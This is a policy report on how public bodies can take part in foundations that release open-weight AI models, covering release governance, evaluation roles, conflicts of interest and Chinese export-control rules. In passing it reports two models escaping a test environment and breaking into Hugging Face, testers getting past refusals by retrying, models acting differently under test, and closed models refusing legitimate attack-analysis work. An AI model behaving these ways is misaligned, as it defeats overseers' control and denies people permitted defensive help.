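# How governments can take part in foundations that release open-weight AI models

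## What open weights, foundations and release decisions are

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies make most of the leading ones. A non-profit foundation can hold such a model instead, as foundations already do for much of the world's shared software. A government can take part in the foundation by funding it, sitting on its board, advising it or testing its models. The public body involved may be a ministry, an agency, a regulator, a municipality, a publicly funded institute or an intergovernmental organisation. The most important decision it can share in is whether to publish a model's weights, because nobody can undo publication.

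Few foundations of this kind have given governments a seat. Most evidence on how this might work therefore comes from software foundations, internet governance and public administration, and it only partly applies here.

### Weights, and what a download allows

A language model is a large calculation. It converts text into numbers, combines them with its own numbers, called weights, and converts the result back into text. Its architecture is the fixed pattern in which it combines these numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the output, so they hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that proposes a tiered approach to open releases, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*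 (2026).

Anyone who has a model's weights, its architecture and the code to run them can run the model on their own machines and pass on copies. They can also fine-tune it, training it further on new examples, perhaps in a language that the developer neglected, or quantise it, storing the weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They can do all this without the developer's cooperation or knowledge, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access, points out. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, but the largest need so much computing power and expertise that Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect mainly well-resourced actors to misuse them.

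Public bodies have their own reasons to want a model's weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists several in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026): they can host the model privately without sending data back to the provider, build on a model that the provider cannot change or withdraw, and do safety research that requires the weights, including some of AISI's own.

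Open weights can also help defenders. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's closed models for the investigation, but they refused much of the work because their guardrails treated analysing an attack like launching one. The investigators then used a quantised copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which helped them work out how the intrusion had happened.

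### Open weights, open source and access through a service

At the closed end of the range, a company keeps the weights on its own machines, and users send questions and get answers through an app or a programming interface (API). Anthropic's Claude works this way.

Open-source AI lies at the other end. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. Under its definition, anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and may study, modify and share it. The developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some of the data may stay private if the developer describes it fully.

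Open-weight models fall in between, though people often call them open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data information the definition requires. Mozilla also describes a more open release by a Swiss public consortium, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

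If a foundation publishes only a model's weights, a public body's experts can test how the model behaves and examine its internals, but they cannot determine what data it was trained on or rebuild it from scratch. The public body should therefore ask exactly which components the foundation plans to publish.

### Why nobody can recall a release

Published software, like released model weights, cannot be recalled, because old copies survive, but its flaws are easier to fix. When the maintainers of a shared program find a flaw, they publish a corrected version, and people running the old one usually want the correction because the flaw puts them at risk. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack mostly puts other people at risk, so someone who downloaded the model for that ability has no reason to install a safer version.

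A company that runs its model as a service can watch for abuse, limit or cut off a user, strengthen the safeguards and withdraw the model. It loses these powers over any copy that someone downloads. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. Their framework is somewhat more credible on this point because Z.ai, one of the leading open-weight developers, co-wrote it with the social enterprise Concordia AI.

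Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of a model can leave out the filters on questions and answers, because they are separate from the model. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is part of the weights, but AISI describes it as often easy to reverse. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, declined some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Users can also weaken safeguards unintentionally, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes does so.

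Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data makes that knowledge harder to add later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes this kind of filtering as promising, especially when it covers a whole field of knowledge. Methods for making a finished model "unlearn" such material have so far been hard to make robust. A foundation therefore makes some of its most useful safety choices before training, long before anyone proposes a release.

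Publishing weights may still be the right choice. The Brookings commentary argues that open models are easier for outsiders to examine and are not inherently less secure. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if the United States abandoned open weights, Chinese models would spread anyway and the risks would grow. Both arguments concern the size of the risk, but they don't change the fact that release is irreversible. A foundation can delay a model by a month and then publish it, though people who would have used it have to wait, but it can't recall weights that it published too early.

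Whether waiting achieves anything depends on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. For example, before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on questions about the practical know-how behind biological risks. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that other leading open-weight models of the time, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, performed comparably. At least on that test, the release added little to what the public could already download.

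### What a foundation does, and who runs it

In this report, a foundation is a non-profit legal body that holds and governs shared software or models. (A "foundation model", by contrast, is a large general-purpose AI model.) Software projects tend to need a foundation when they outgrow their founders. A loose group of programmers cannot easily own a trademark, accept a grant or employ anyone, so individuals end up doing these things in their own names. Michlmayr (2021), in *Growing Open Source Projects with a Stable Foundation*, mentions several projects that ran into trouble because key assets belonged to people who no longer represented the project's interests.

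The foundation takes over the money, servers, domain names and trademarks. It signs contracts, pays staff or contractors, insures its directors and sets rules for how people take part. It also enforces the trademarks. For instance, Firefox's makers can use its trademark to remove downloads that bundle the browser with a costly subscription. This power could matter more for models than for software. A foundation cannot retrieve weights it has released, but it may be able to stop others from presenting a copy with the safeguards removed as the original.

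A foundation usually has a board of directors, which governs the organisation's budget, contracts, staff and by-laws, and a technical committee or similar group of senior developers, which governs the project and decides which contributions to accept and which design to follow. Michlmayr writes that most software foundations keep the two bodies separate, and that separating funding from technical control is a widely shared principle, meant to prevent donors from buying influence over the code. At the Open Infrastructure Foundation, a person can lead a project even if their employer has never joined the foundation. Some foundations also limit how many directors may come from the same company.

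This separation is a risk for a public body that joins to influence release decisions. Publishing a new version of a program is routine technical work, and under the usual division a ministry with a board seat would have no say in it. Publishing the weights of a powerful model requires technical judgement but also involves legal exposure and public safety, so it does not clearly belong to either the board or the technical committee. Software practice does not settle who should decide, because maintainers can correct a bad version of a program with the next one. The founding documents need to name the body that decides. Otherwise, a government may pay for a seat and find that another body makes the release decisions.

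### The five questions of release governance

Release governance is an organisation's set of rules for who decides on the release of a model's weights, on what evidence, in what stages, under what licence, and with what duties afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* describes governance as lagging behind capabilities on "how, when, and whether" to release. Moonshot's two big releases of 2026, Kimi K3 and its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro, show how a company handles some of these questions.

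Moonshot made the decisions itself, as developers normally do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is no established way to check, before release, whether a developer has accepted a reasonable level of risk. A foundation could give the decision to its board, its technical committee or a separate panel, and could give public bodies a vote, an advisory role or no role.

Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (code that turns a software flaw into an attack) and reduced it before releasing the weights. As Maier observed at the time, nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did test Kimi K3. They published a joint assessment on 23 July, after the launch but four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights.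 The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the two institutes to a selective set of tests, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026). A public body that wants better evidence than this needs a written right of access. It also needs to interpret the results cautiously, because models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, and a failure to find a danger does not show that the danger is small.

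Moonshot released both K3 and K3.1 Pro in stages. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot offered K3 as a service first and planned to publish the weights about ten days later. It did much the same with K3.1 Pro in the autumn. A staged release widens access in steps, for example from vetted testers to a monitored service to public download. The developer can stop the release at any step before public download.

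A licence sets the terms on which others may use the weights. If it forbids harmful uses, the model does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires freedom to use it for any purpose. But a foundation that permits every use gives up a legal ground for objecting to abuse, although that ground is weaker than it appears because a developer cannot see what people do with private copies. The law is also unsettled, and the Open Source Initiative leaves open whether parameters need a licence at all or are free by their nature.

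After a foundation releases a model, its duties must be ones it can carry out without controlling the copies. It can publish the flaws it learns of, collect incident reports, issue corrected versions and record the reasons for its decisions. Corrections reach only the users who install them, so a foundation that promises to "fix" a released model is committing to less than a company that promises to fix a model it hosts itself.

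### Where open-weight models stand in late 2026

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model on an index combining many tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

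General ability is a rough guide to danger, so estimates of hacking ability matter more for release decisions. In July 2026 AISI found that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models trailed those of the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, which models attempted five times each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as closed models from four months before. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole computer networks. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because there were few of them and none included active defenders. The estimate does not cover dangerous capabilities in other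 areas, such as biology.

AISI also warned that the figure might not last, since two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026 and open models might not repeat them. Open models had still not repeated them by July 2026, when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on the same attack. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, although it completed the attack once in ten attempts. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by December the new Kimi matched a closed model from June on three harder simulations, and that the gap had "broadly held".

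AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A foundation can also use the gap to judge what is at stake in a release. Publishing a model well behind the best open ones adds little risk, at least in hacking, but publishing one that overtakes them gives everyone less time to prepare. A public body with a vote on the release would share responsibility for that.

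So far such votes are rare, and governments hold seats in few foundations. Companies make most release decisions, and all the open-weight developers that the Brookings commentary lists are companies, including Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Public institutions can also produce an open model of their own, as the Swiss consortium did.

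## Choosing which role a public body should take

A public body can take part in a foundation in seven main ways, listed here from least to most formal control. It can use the foundation's models, contribute staff or code, fund the work, test the models independently, advise without a vote, vote as a member, or found and own the organisation. A regulator has a separate role, enforcing the law from outside the foundation. A role with less formal control can still have more influence. For example, a test that reveals a serious danger may change a release decision more than one vote on a large board.

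Most of the examples below come from open-source software, where a mistaken release is easier to correct.

### Using, contributing and funding

A public body that only uses a foundation's models contributes little beyond fault reports and explanations of what its services need, and it has no say in whether the foundation releases a model. It risks building services on a model that the foundation later stops maintaining, although it can keep running the copies it has. It needs staff who can choose a model, test it on the intended task and run it securely. It also needs to know what it already depends on. Linåker, Nummelin Carlberg and O'Riordan interviewed an open-source specialist at the Dutch tax administration for *Public Sector Open Source Program Offices* (2026). The specialist said that everybody there thinks they don't use open source, but that 80 to 90% of their software development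 relies on it.

A contributor lends staff or supplies code, tests or data. For a model, this could mean collecting texts in a national language or screening the training data for dangerous material. Screening gives the contributor some influence over the model's risks, but no formal say in the release unless its staff also sit on the body that decides. Its engineers may end up spending their time on other people's priorities. The contributor needs machine-learning or data specialists, and managers who will let them work in public. Germany's Centre for Digital Sovereignty contributes to software this way. It assembles openDesk, an office suite for civil servants, from open programs such as Nextcloud and Jitsi, and passes improvements back to their developers.

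A funder has the most influence before it pays. It can make a grant conditional on outside testing before any release, or on the foundation publishing the evidence behind its release decision. Once the foundation has spent the money, the funder can only threaten to withhold the next grant. Because funding a foundation usually doesn't give control over its technical decisions, a ministry could end up paying for a model whose release it opposes.

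The foundation may also come to depend on its funder. Amsterdam pays about two-thirds of the development costs of Signalen, an open system that Dutch municipalities use to handle residents' complaints, and around 15 municipalities cover the rest. Linåker and colleagues report an estimate that the project needs support from 30 to 40 municipalities to last. A funder needs people who can write and monitor a grant agreement and who know enough about the technology to tell whether the foundation has kept to it.

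### Testing and advising

A public body acting as an independent evaluator provides skilled testers, computing power and sometimes secret knowledge. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive information. For instance, a foundation's staff are unlikely to know which details about biological weapons a hostile group still lacks.

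The evaluator influences a release through its evidence, which the foundation may ignore unless its rules forbid this. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, stated that it was not a regulator, was not responsible for developers' release decisions and did not aim to label any system "safe". It kept its methods confidential to stop anyone manipulating the tests, and planned to publish only some of its results. A foundation that has promised to give reasons for its decisions would need to agree with the evaluator in advance what it may quote.

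Test results can also be hard to interpret. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks set by UK AISI / CAISI, while the strongest models did so in 20 of them on average. This result offers only limited reassurance, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks and the estimate of its overall hacking ability rested on this one benchmark. An evaluator therefore needs people who can explain uncertainty to a board, as well as people who can run the tests.

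Switzerland has tried the role of tester with open source software. In *Pilot project for testing security vulnerabilities in open source software* (2025), the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes how it and a separate test institute examined TYPO3, which runs websites, and QGIS, which makes maps. Security officers from all three levels of government helped choose the programs. The institute did the technical analysis, and the NCSC passed the findings to the developers. The testers found eight flaws in TYPO3 and its extensions and six in parts of QGIS, and the developers fixed all the relevant ones within 90 days. A model foundation could copy this division of labour but not the timetable, because its testers would have to finish before the weights were released.

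Evaluators can also bring bad publicity to the project they test. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and a security company examined the code of Mastodon, a social network, and Matrix, an open standard for messaging. They found two high-risk flaws in Mastodon, according to heise online's *BSI discovers serious vulnerabilities in Mastodon, some minor ones in Matrix*. Element, which builds on Matrix and had an obvious interest in the coverage, complained in *BSI funds security analysis of Matrix* that heise's coverage was inaccurate and turned a good result for Matrix into bad news. Heise later corrected the headline. A public tester can reduce this risk by publishing a plain summary alongside its report.

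A public body that advises without a vote contributes time and knowledge of law, security or public services. It sees proposals early and can object, but the foundation can overrule it. If the rules require a written answer to its advice, the foundation has to explain its decision. Its main risk is that the public takes its presence as approval of a release it argued against. It needs a delegate who can follow a technical report and speak for the whole government, so ministries have to agree on a position beforehand. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, has a standing committee through which governments advise it.

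France's digital directorate, DINUM, is a member of the foundation behind Matrix, but its role is partly advisory. Tchap, the secure messaging service for French officials, runs on Matrix. In October 2025 DINUM became the first government member of the foundation and committed to taking part in its governance, according to *DINUM becoming the first government to join the Matrix.org Foundation* (2025). Members pay an annual fee and can seek a seat on the governing board. The board has committees and working groups, but it only advises the Guardians, the foundation's legal directors. A public body should therefore check what powers a board seat carries before assuming that it includes a vote on the foundation's decisions.

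### Voting and owning

A public body that joins a foundation as a voting member usually pays a fee, sends a delegate and takes part in decisions. If those decisions include whether to release a model, the public body shares responsibility for the outcome even when the other members outvote it. Its delegate needs authority to vote without consulting a minister each time, legal advice on liability, and help from someone who can challenge the technical evidence.

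OS2, a Danish network founded in 2012, gives public bodies control over shared software. Members govern it through a general council, and each municipality chooses which projects to join and help pay for. OS2's chief executive told Linåker and colleagues that some projects need 20 to 40 municipalities to share the cost at a fair price, while others need only 2 to 5. Members of a model foundation cannot opt out of a release the way a municipality can stay out of an OS2 project, because published weights also reach the countries that voted against publishing them.

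A public body that acts as founder has its greatest influence before the first model exists, when it writes the rules on who makes decisions. It provides money, staff and political backing. It also takes the largest risk, because the public will blame it for a harmful release and other countries may see the foundation as a tool of the state that owns it. The founder needs lawyers, managers and engineers for many years, including after a change of government.

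Several European states jointly founded the Digital Commons EDIC, a consortium for shared open technology. NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* reports that the founding states unanimously approved its director, who comes from a French government agency, and that the Dutch central government's chief information officer chairs its assembly. Shared ownership makes it harder for one state to dominate, but each founder gives up some control.

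### Why the regulator belongs outside

A regulator's power comes from the law, so it does not need a seat in the foundation. It can demand information, order corrections or impose fines, and where the law requires a licence it can refuse one. It needs investigators and lawyers as well as technical staff. Joining the foundation would give it little extra power and make its later judgments easier to challenge.

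Public bodies can accumulate conflicting roles without planning to. The BSI, which examined Matrix and Mastodon, is also responsible for market surveillance under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's product-security law. openCode, the German administration's code-sharing platform, has supported a security tool called DevGuard. In slides published by FOSSGIS (2025), a German association for open mapping software, the presenters said they were talking to the BSI as market-surveillance authority and wanted it to formally accept the tool's algorithms. One public body would then be judging a tool that another had supported. Makers of rival tools could reasonably ask whether the BSI would treat them equally, although the arrangement is not improper in itself.

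### Whether the public body has the staff

Many public bodies would struggle to fill the more demanding roles. Osborne, Boehm and Jimenez Santamaria studied open source in the European public sector for the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many large software projects. They surveyed the field and drew on interviews with several people from public open-source offices. The foundation's *Key Insights from "The European Public Sector Open Source Opportunity"* (2023) lists the barriers they found: decision-makers know too little about open source, procurement processes are outdated, technical skills are scarce, senior managers often fail to back projects, and coordination between sectors and dedicated funding are lacking.

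The summary does not give the frequency of each barrier. The Linux Foundation also benefits when governments take part in open source, and on the same page it invites public agencies to join its European branch for free. However, Linåker and Muto (2025) found the same trouble with skills, procurement and leadership in the earlier research they reviewed for *Advancing Digital Government through Open Source Indicators*, a study of 16 digitally mature countries. One explanation for the lack of skills was a long tradition of outsourcing.

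More recent figures suggest that many organisations remain only users. The Linux Foundation (2025) surveyed more than 300 European IT leaders. *Open Source as Europe's Strategic Advantage* (Osborne and Lawson, 2025) reports that 42% of organisations actively contribute to the open-source projects they depend on, while 30% use open source without contributing. The survey also covered private companies, so the shares for public bodies may differ.

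Some public bodies build the missing skills in an open source programme office, a team that helps an organisation use, release and collaborate on open software. Linåker and colleagues mapped 23 of these in Europe in spring 2023 and chose 16 cases that varied in region, level of government, aims, size and age. They held 17 interviews with 18 people, grouped the answers by theme and checked the results in two focus groups. They identified six types:

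| Type of office | What it mainly does | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National government | Turns national policy into guidance, shared catalogues and sometimes software | 3–70 | DINUM's free software unit, France |
| Single institution | Helps the institution's own developers use and release software | 2–4 | European Commission |
| Local government | Supports a city's or region's digital services | 3–30 | Bratislava |
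| Association | Lets member bodies pool money and skills for shared projects | 1–10 | OS2, Denmark |
| Academic | Helps researchers publish software | 2–10 | Trinity College Dublin |
| Independent organisation | Builds tools for public bodies without formal ties to them | 25 | Code for Romania |

An office like this could help a public body act as a user, contributor, funder or member. It would be less useful to a public body acting as an evaluator, because its staff typically cover management, law, community work and software engineering, not tests for dangerous abilities. Linåker and colleagues leave open-source AI to future research. An association may be the most promising type of office for small public bodies, since several municipalities or agencies could share one specialist.

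The study is better evidence on how these offices work than on whether a government needs one. It recommends that national governments create them, but most interviewees held senior positions in such offices. The European Commission paid for the study and helped choose the cases, which included its own office.

### Which roles conflict

Two roles conflict when one gives the public body a reason to do the other badly. Some combinations are harmless, such as using a model and contributing to it, but others need a safeguard or should not happen.

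| Combination | What can go wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator and voting member | The regulator may have to investigate a release that it approved | Give the vote to another public body |
| Regulator and evaluator | The foundation may hide problems from testers who can punish it, or present a good result as legal approval | Use separate teams and limit what they share |
| Funder and evaluator | A bad result makes the public body's own spending look wasteful | Separate the budgets and add an outside tester |
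| Evaluator and voting member | The testers may adjust their findings to suit the vote they plan to cast | Let the testers report to the voters without voting |
| Founder and regulator | The state may go easy on its own foundation | Use a regulator that the founding ministry does not control |
| User and evaluator | Testers may favour a model that their own government needs | Disclose the interest |

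A public evaluator may not be independent of a public funder even if the two have different names. AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so if that department funded a foundation, AISI would be testing models that its own parent department had paid for. A broader national mandate can raise similar doubts. CAISI, for example, is meant to help "advance American leadership in AI" and also compares American models with those of adversaries. Its tests may be accurate, but a foundation with Chinese or European members would probably want a second evaluator.

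Using AI models and testing them can work well together if the public body is open about doing both. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, lists an agreement under which CAISI will support the evaluation of AI during federal procurement. The testers learn what agencies need, and the agencies get better evidence before they buy. Combining the two roles becomes risky if agencies need a particular model so badly that the testers feel pressure to pass it.

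### A choice for a mid-sized country

Suppose a foundation invites a mid-sized country to join. The country has ten evaluation specialists, a small budget and no model of its own. Its best main role is independent evaluator, because it already has the scarce skill this role needs. Its ministries can also use the foundation's models, and its evaluators can advise the people who decide on releases, as long as the evaluators do not vote on those decisions.

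In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had two dozen researchers and still lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. It chose models by their estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be. A team of ten should be more selective and focus on one or two subjects. It could test whether safeguards hold in the national language, which larger institutes may neglect, and run a few cyber tests with a partner.

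The team does not have to build all its tools either. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that it was publishing parts of its evaluation software, and it has recently worked with Australia and Germany. In 2024 it counted ten similar bodies in an international network and had already run several joint tests with its American counterpart.

A second country's tests could also fill a gap in American oversight. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in August 2026 that the White House's planned voluntary review of advanced models would leave out open ones (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Hess (2026) adds that the exemption reportedly covers open-weight models from US companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework (*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). If the foundation builds on an American open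 model, its members may therefore start with little public evidence about that model.

The other roles suit this country less well. A small grant would buy little influence and give the evaluators a stake in the result. Founding a new organisation would use up the budget before there was any model to test. A vote is more attractive, but the specialists would have to spend time on budgets and by-laws and could no longer present their findings as independent. If the government later wants a vote, it should send a delegate from a ministry that does not supervise the evaluators or regulate the foundation.

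Before it accepts, the country should ask for a written agreement that gives its team access to the weights well before the planned release, along with a version whose outer safeguards are off, so that the team can measure what the model can do. UK AISI and CAISI tested American closed models in this way. The agreement should also let the team publish its main findings and require the foundation to answer them in writing before it decides. If the foundation refuses, the country can remain a user and have its specialists test the weights after publication. Those tests would help its ministries decide which models to adopt, but would come too late to affect the release.

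## Checking what the law requires before weights are released

A foundation's by-laws can set who votes on a release, but they cannot exempt the foundation or its partners from the law. Legal duties vary by country, and several countries' laws can apply to one release. Suppose a company in Hangzhou gives a model to a foundation in Brussels, which then publishes the weights on an American website. Chinese export law may apply when the model leaves Hangzhou, EU law when the foundation offers it to Europeans, and American export and sanctions rules when the weights go onto the website.

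### What China's draft export list covers

Chinese law treats any transfer of technology out of the country as an export, whether it happens through trade, investment or technical cooperation. A government catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted ones, which need a licence. Exporters can freely send unlisted technologies abroad once they have registered the contract, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The government revises the catalogue often, and in July 2025 it added several battery technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation, interprets these additions as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in those technologies.

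On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 more technologies. Their Announcement No. 48 (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026) lists 23 of them under AI, covering large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools), computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 concern solar power and biomedicine. Of the 40, the draft would prohibit 14 and restrict 26. The public had until 15 November to comment.

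The AI entries that matter most to someone releasing a model are these:

| Technology | Proposed status | What brings it onto the list |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Restricted | At least 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten |
| Models trained on "important data" | Restricted | The data, whatever the model's size |
| Models trained on "core data" | Prohibited | The data, which Chinese law ties to national security and similar interests |
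| Advanced agents | Restricted | Performance levels such as 20-step plans, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools |
| Agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | The main purpose of the agent |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Restricted | The function |
| AI-driven creation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited | The function |

The size thresholds are very likely in the official draft, although they first circulated in press reports and social media posts, and accounts of them differed. Saillofest (2026), in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA*, wrote on the day of the announcement that the draft left the threshold for a later version, and took the figures of 2 trillion parameters and a top-ten place from Bloomberg. However, Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft's first annex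 item by item and finds all three tests for large models under the code 266504X. Token Runner is a little-known site, but it quotes the Chinese wording. The better-known Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网) gives the same parameter count in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), and a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV gives all three tests.

The draft would restrict a model that meets any one of its tests, and the tests measure different things. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters used for each piece of text, times the number of pieces the model trains on. Many very large models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. For example, a model with 2 trillion parameters might use 50 billion of them for each piece and train on 30 trillion pieces. Its training would take about 6 × (5 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ×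 (3 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is less than a tenth of the draft's computing threshold, but the draft would still restrict the model because of its parameter count.

The top-ten test can cover much smaller models. It depends on "mainstream" public evaluations at the time of export, so a model could meet the test in March and no longer meet it in July, even if its weights haven't changed. Two developers could also disagree about which rankings count. A foundation that relies on this test should keep a dated record of the rankings it used.

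The entries on hacking are harder to apply because they appear to be meant for specialised technology, but a general model can also find software flaws and write exploits, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did in Moonshot's own tests. If the final catalogue does not say whether a general model's abilities count, a Chinese developer should ask the ministry before publishing a strong model. The answer matters because China allows restricted technology to be exported with a licence but bans the export of prohibited technology.

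### Registration now and a licence later

The draft is only a proposal, but one duty took effect on the day it appeared. Until the revised catalogue is in force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register on the commerce ministry's online platform. This includes exports that had started but not finished by 16 October. The ministry's announcement lists four cases:

- The exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
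- The exporter licenses technology held in China for use abroad.
- A foreign party becomes the owner or controller of the Chinese holder.
- The ministry specifically requires registration.

The exporter must identify itself, the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value of the deal. These requirements suit a contract between two companies better than a public download, which has no single recipient or price. But an open licence allows people abroad to use the technology, and at least one developer has registered its open releases.

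That developer is MiniMax, which told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. The evidence on DeepSeek is weaker. It comes from a 22 October post by Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to CCTV, saying that both companies had "successfully completed the registration process and obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Stan (2026) reported the post in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* but could not verify it, and neither company immediately answered Reuters.

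The post makes registration sound like permission, but the announcement only requires companies to register. Registration did not open foreign markets to DeepSeek either, since people abroad were already using its models (*China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control*, 2026). A foundation receiving a Chinese model should therefore ask for the registration record and check which models it covers. A statement that MiniMax has registered would not be enough, because the company registered only some of its models.

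If the ministries adopt the draft, exporters of restricted technology will need a licence, but licences for open releases will be easier to get. 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), CCTV's transcript of the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, lists open-sourcing among the cases that would receive an automatic licence or similar help. The ministry said this would "basically" let exporters proceed as soon as they file. It also listed joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards, both of which a foundation might organise.

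The controls would not cover technology that is already public through an open release or an academic paper. A foreign foundation could keep hosting, studying and fine-tuning Chinese weights it downloaded before the rules changed. But a new version is a new export, even if the company published the previous one.

An automatic licence would probably delay few releases, but it would give the government advance notice of each one and a point at which it could later impose conditions. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a commentary, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can close off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the authorities had already discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models with large companies in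 July.

So far the new rules have not stopped large releases. In November Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily (人民日报), calls it the world's largest open model in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). The model's predecessor had 2.8 trillion parameters, so Kimi K3.1 Pro must be above the draft's threshold. The newspaper presents the release as a national success and does not mention whether Moonshot registered it.

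Token Runner found no final catalogue on the ministry's site on 28 October. The People's Daily report of 21 November, six days after the consultation closed, mentions none either. Exporters should keep registering until the ministries publish a final text with an effective date. They should then check the thresholds again, because the ministries invited comments on them.

### What this means for a foundation outside China

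The exporter must register, so this duty would normally fall on a Chinese company rather than the foreign foundation that receives the model. The foundation still depends on the company registering correctly, so it should make registration, and later a licence, a condition of the agreement, and should not announce a release date until it has the paperwork.

The order of publication and transfer could also matter. If a company hands over a model before publishing its weights, it is transferring ownership abroad, and the easier treatment for open-sourcing may not cover that, even if the foundation intends to publish the weights a month later. Publishing first is legally simpler, but then the foundation and its government members can't decide whether to release the weights. A foundation that wants to make that decision should ask the ministry in advance how it would treat the transfer.

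Independent testing raises a similar problem. Under the draft, letting foreigners use a restricted model through an API, app or website does not count as exporting it, nor does putting a lightweight version on users' devices. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad does count, although a company that uses its own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence. A public evaluator outside China could therefore test a Chinese model through a service, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. But if the evaluator wants the unpublished weights, which allow much more thorough tests, the developer may need a licence to send them. The foundation should allow time for licensing in its release plan.

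Membership in the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted, might make it easier for a country to obtain restricted technology through a foundation. The ministry promised further support for exports needed for capacity-building, technology sharing and rule-making among the organization's members, though it gave no details.

### The voluntary American review

The US federal government takes a lighter approach to releases. In June 2026 the president issued an executive order on testing advanced AI models before release. The review framework reported in August is voluntary and reportedly exempts US companies' open models, so an American foundation would not need the reviewers' approval to publish weights. But if the framework stays unpublished, the foundation would struggle to find out whether the exemption covers a non-profit or a model built on Chinese weights.

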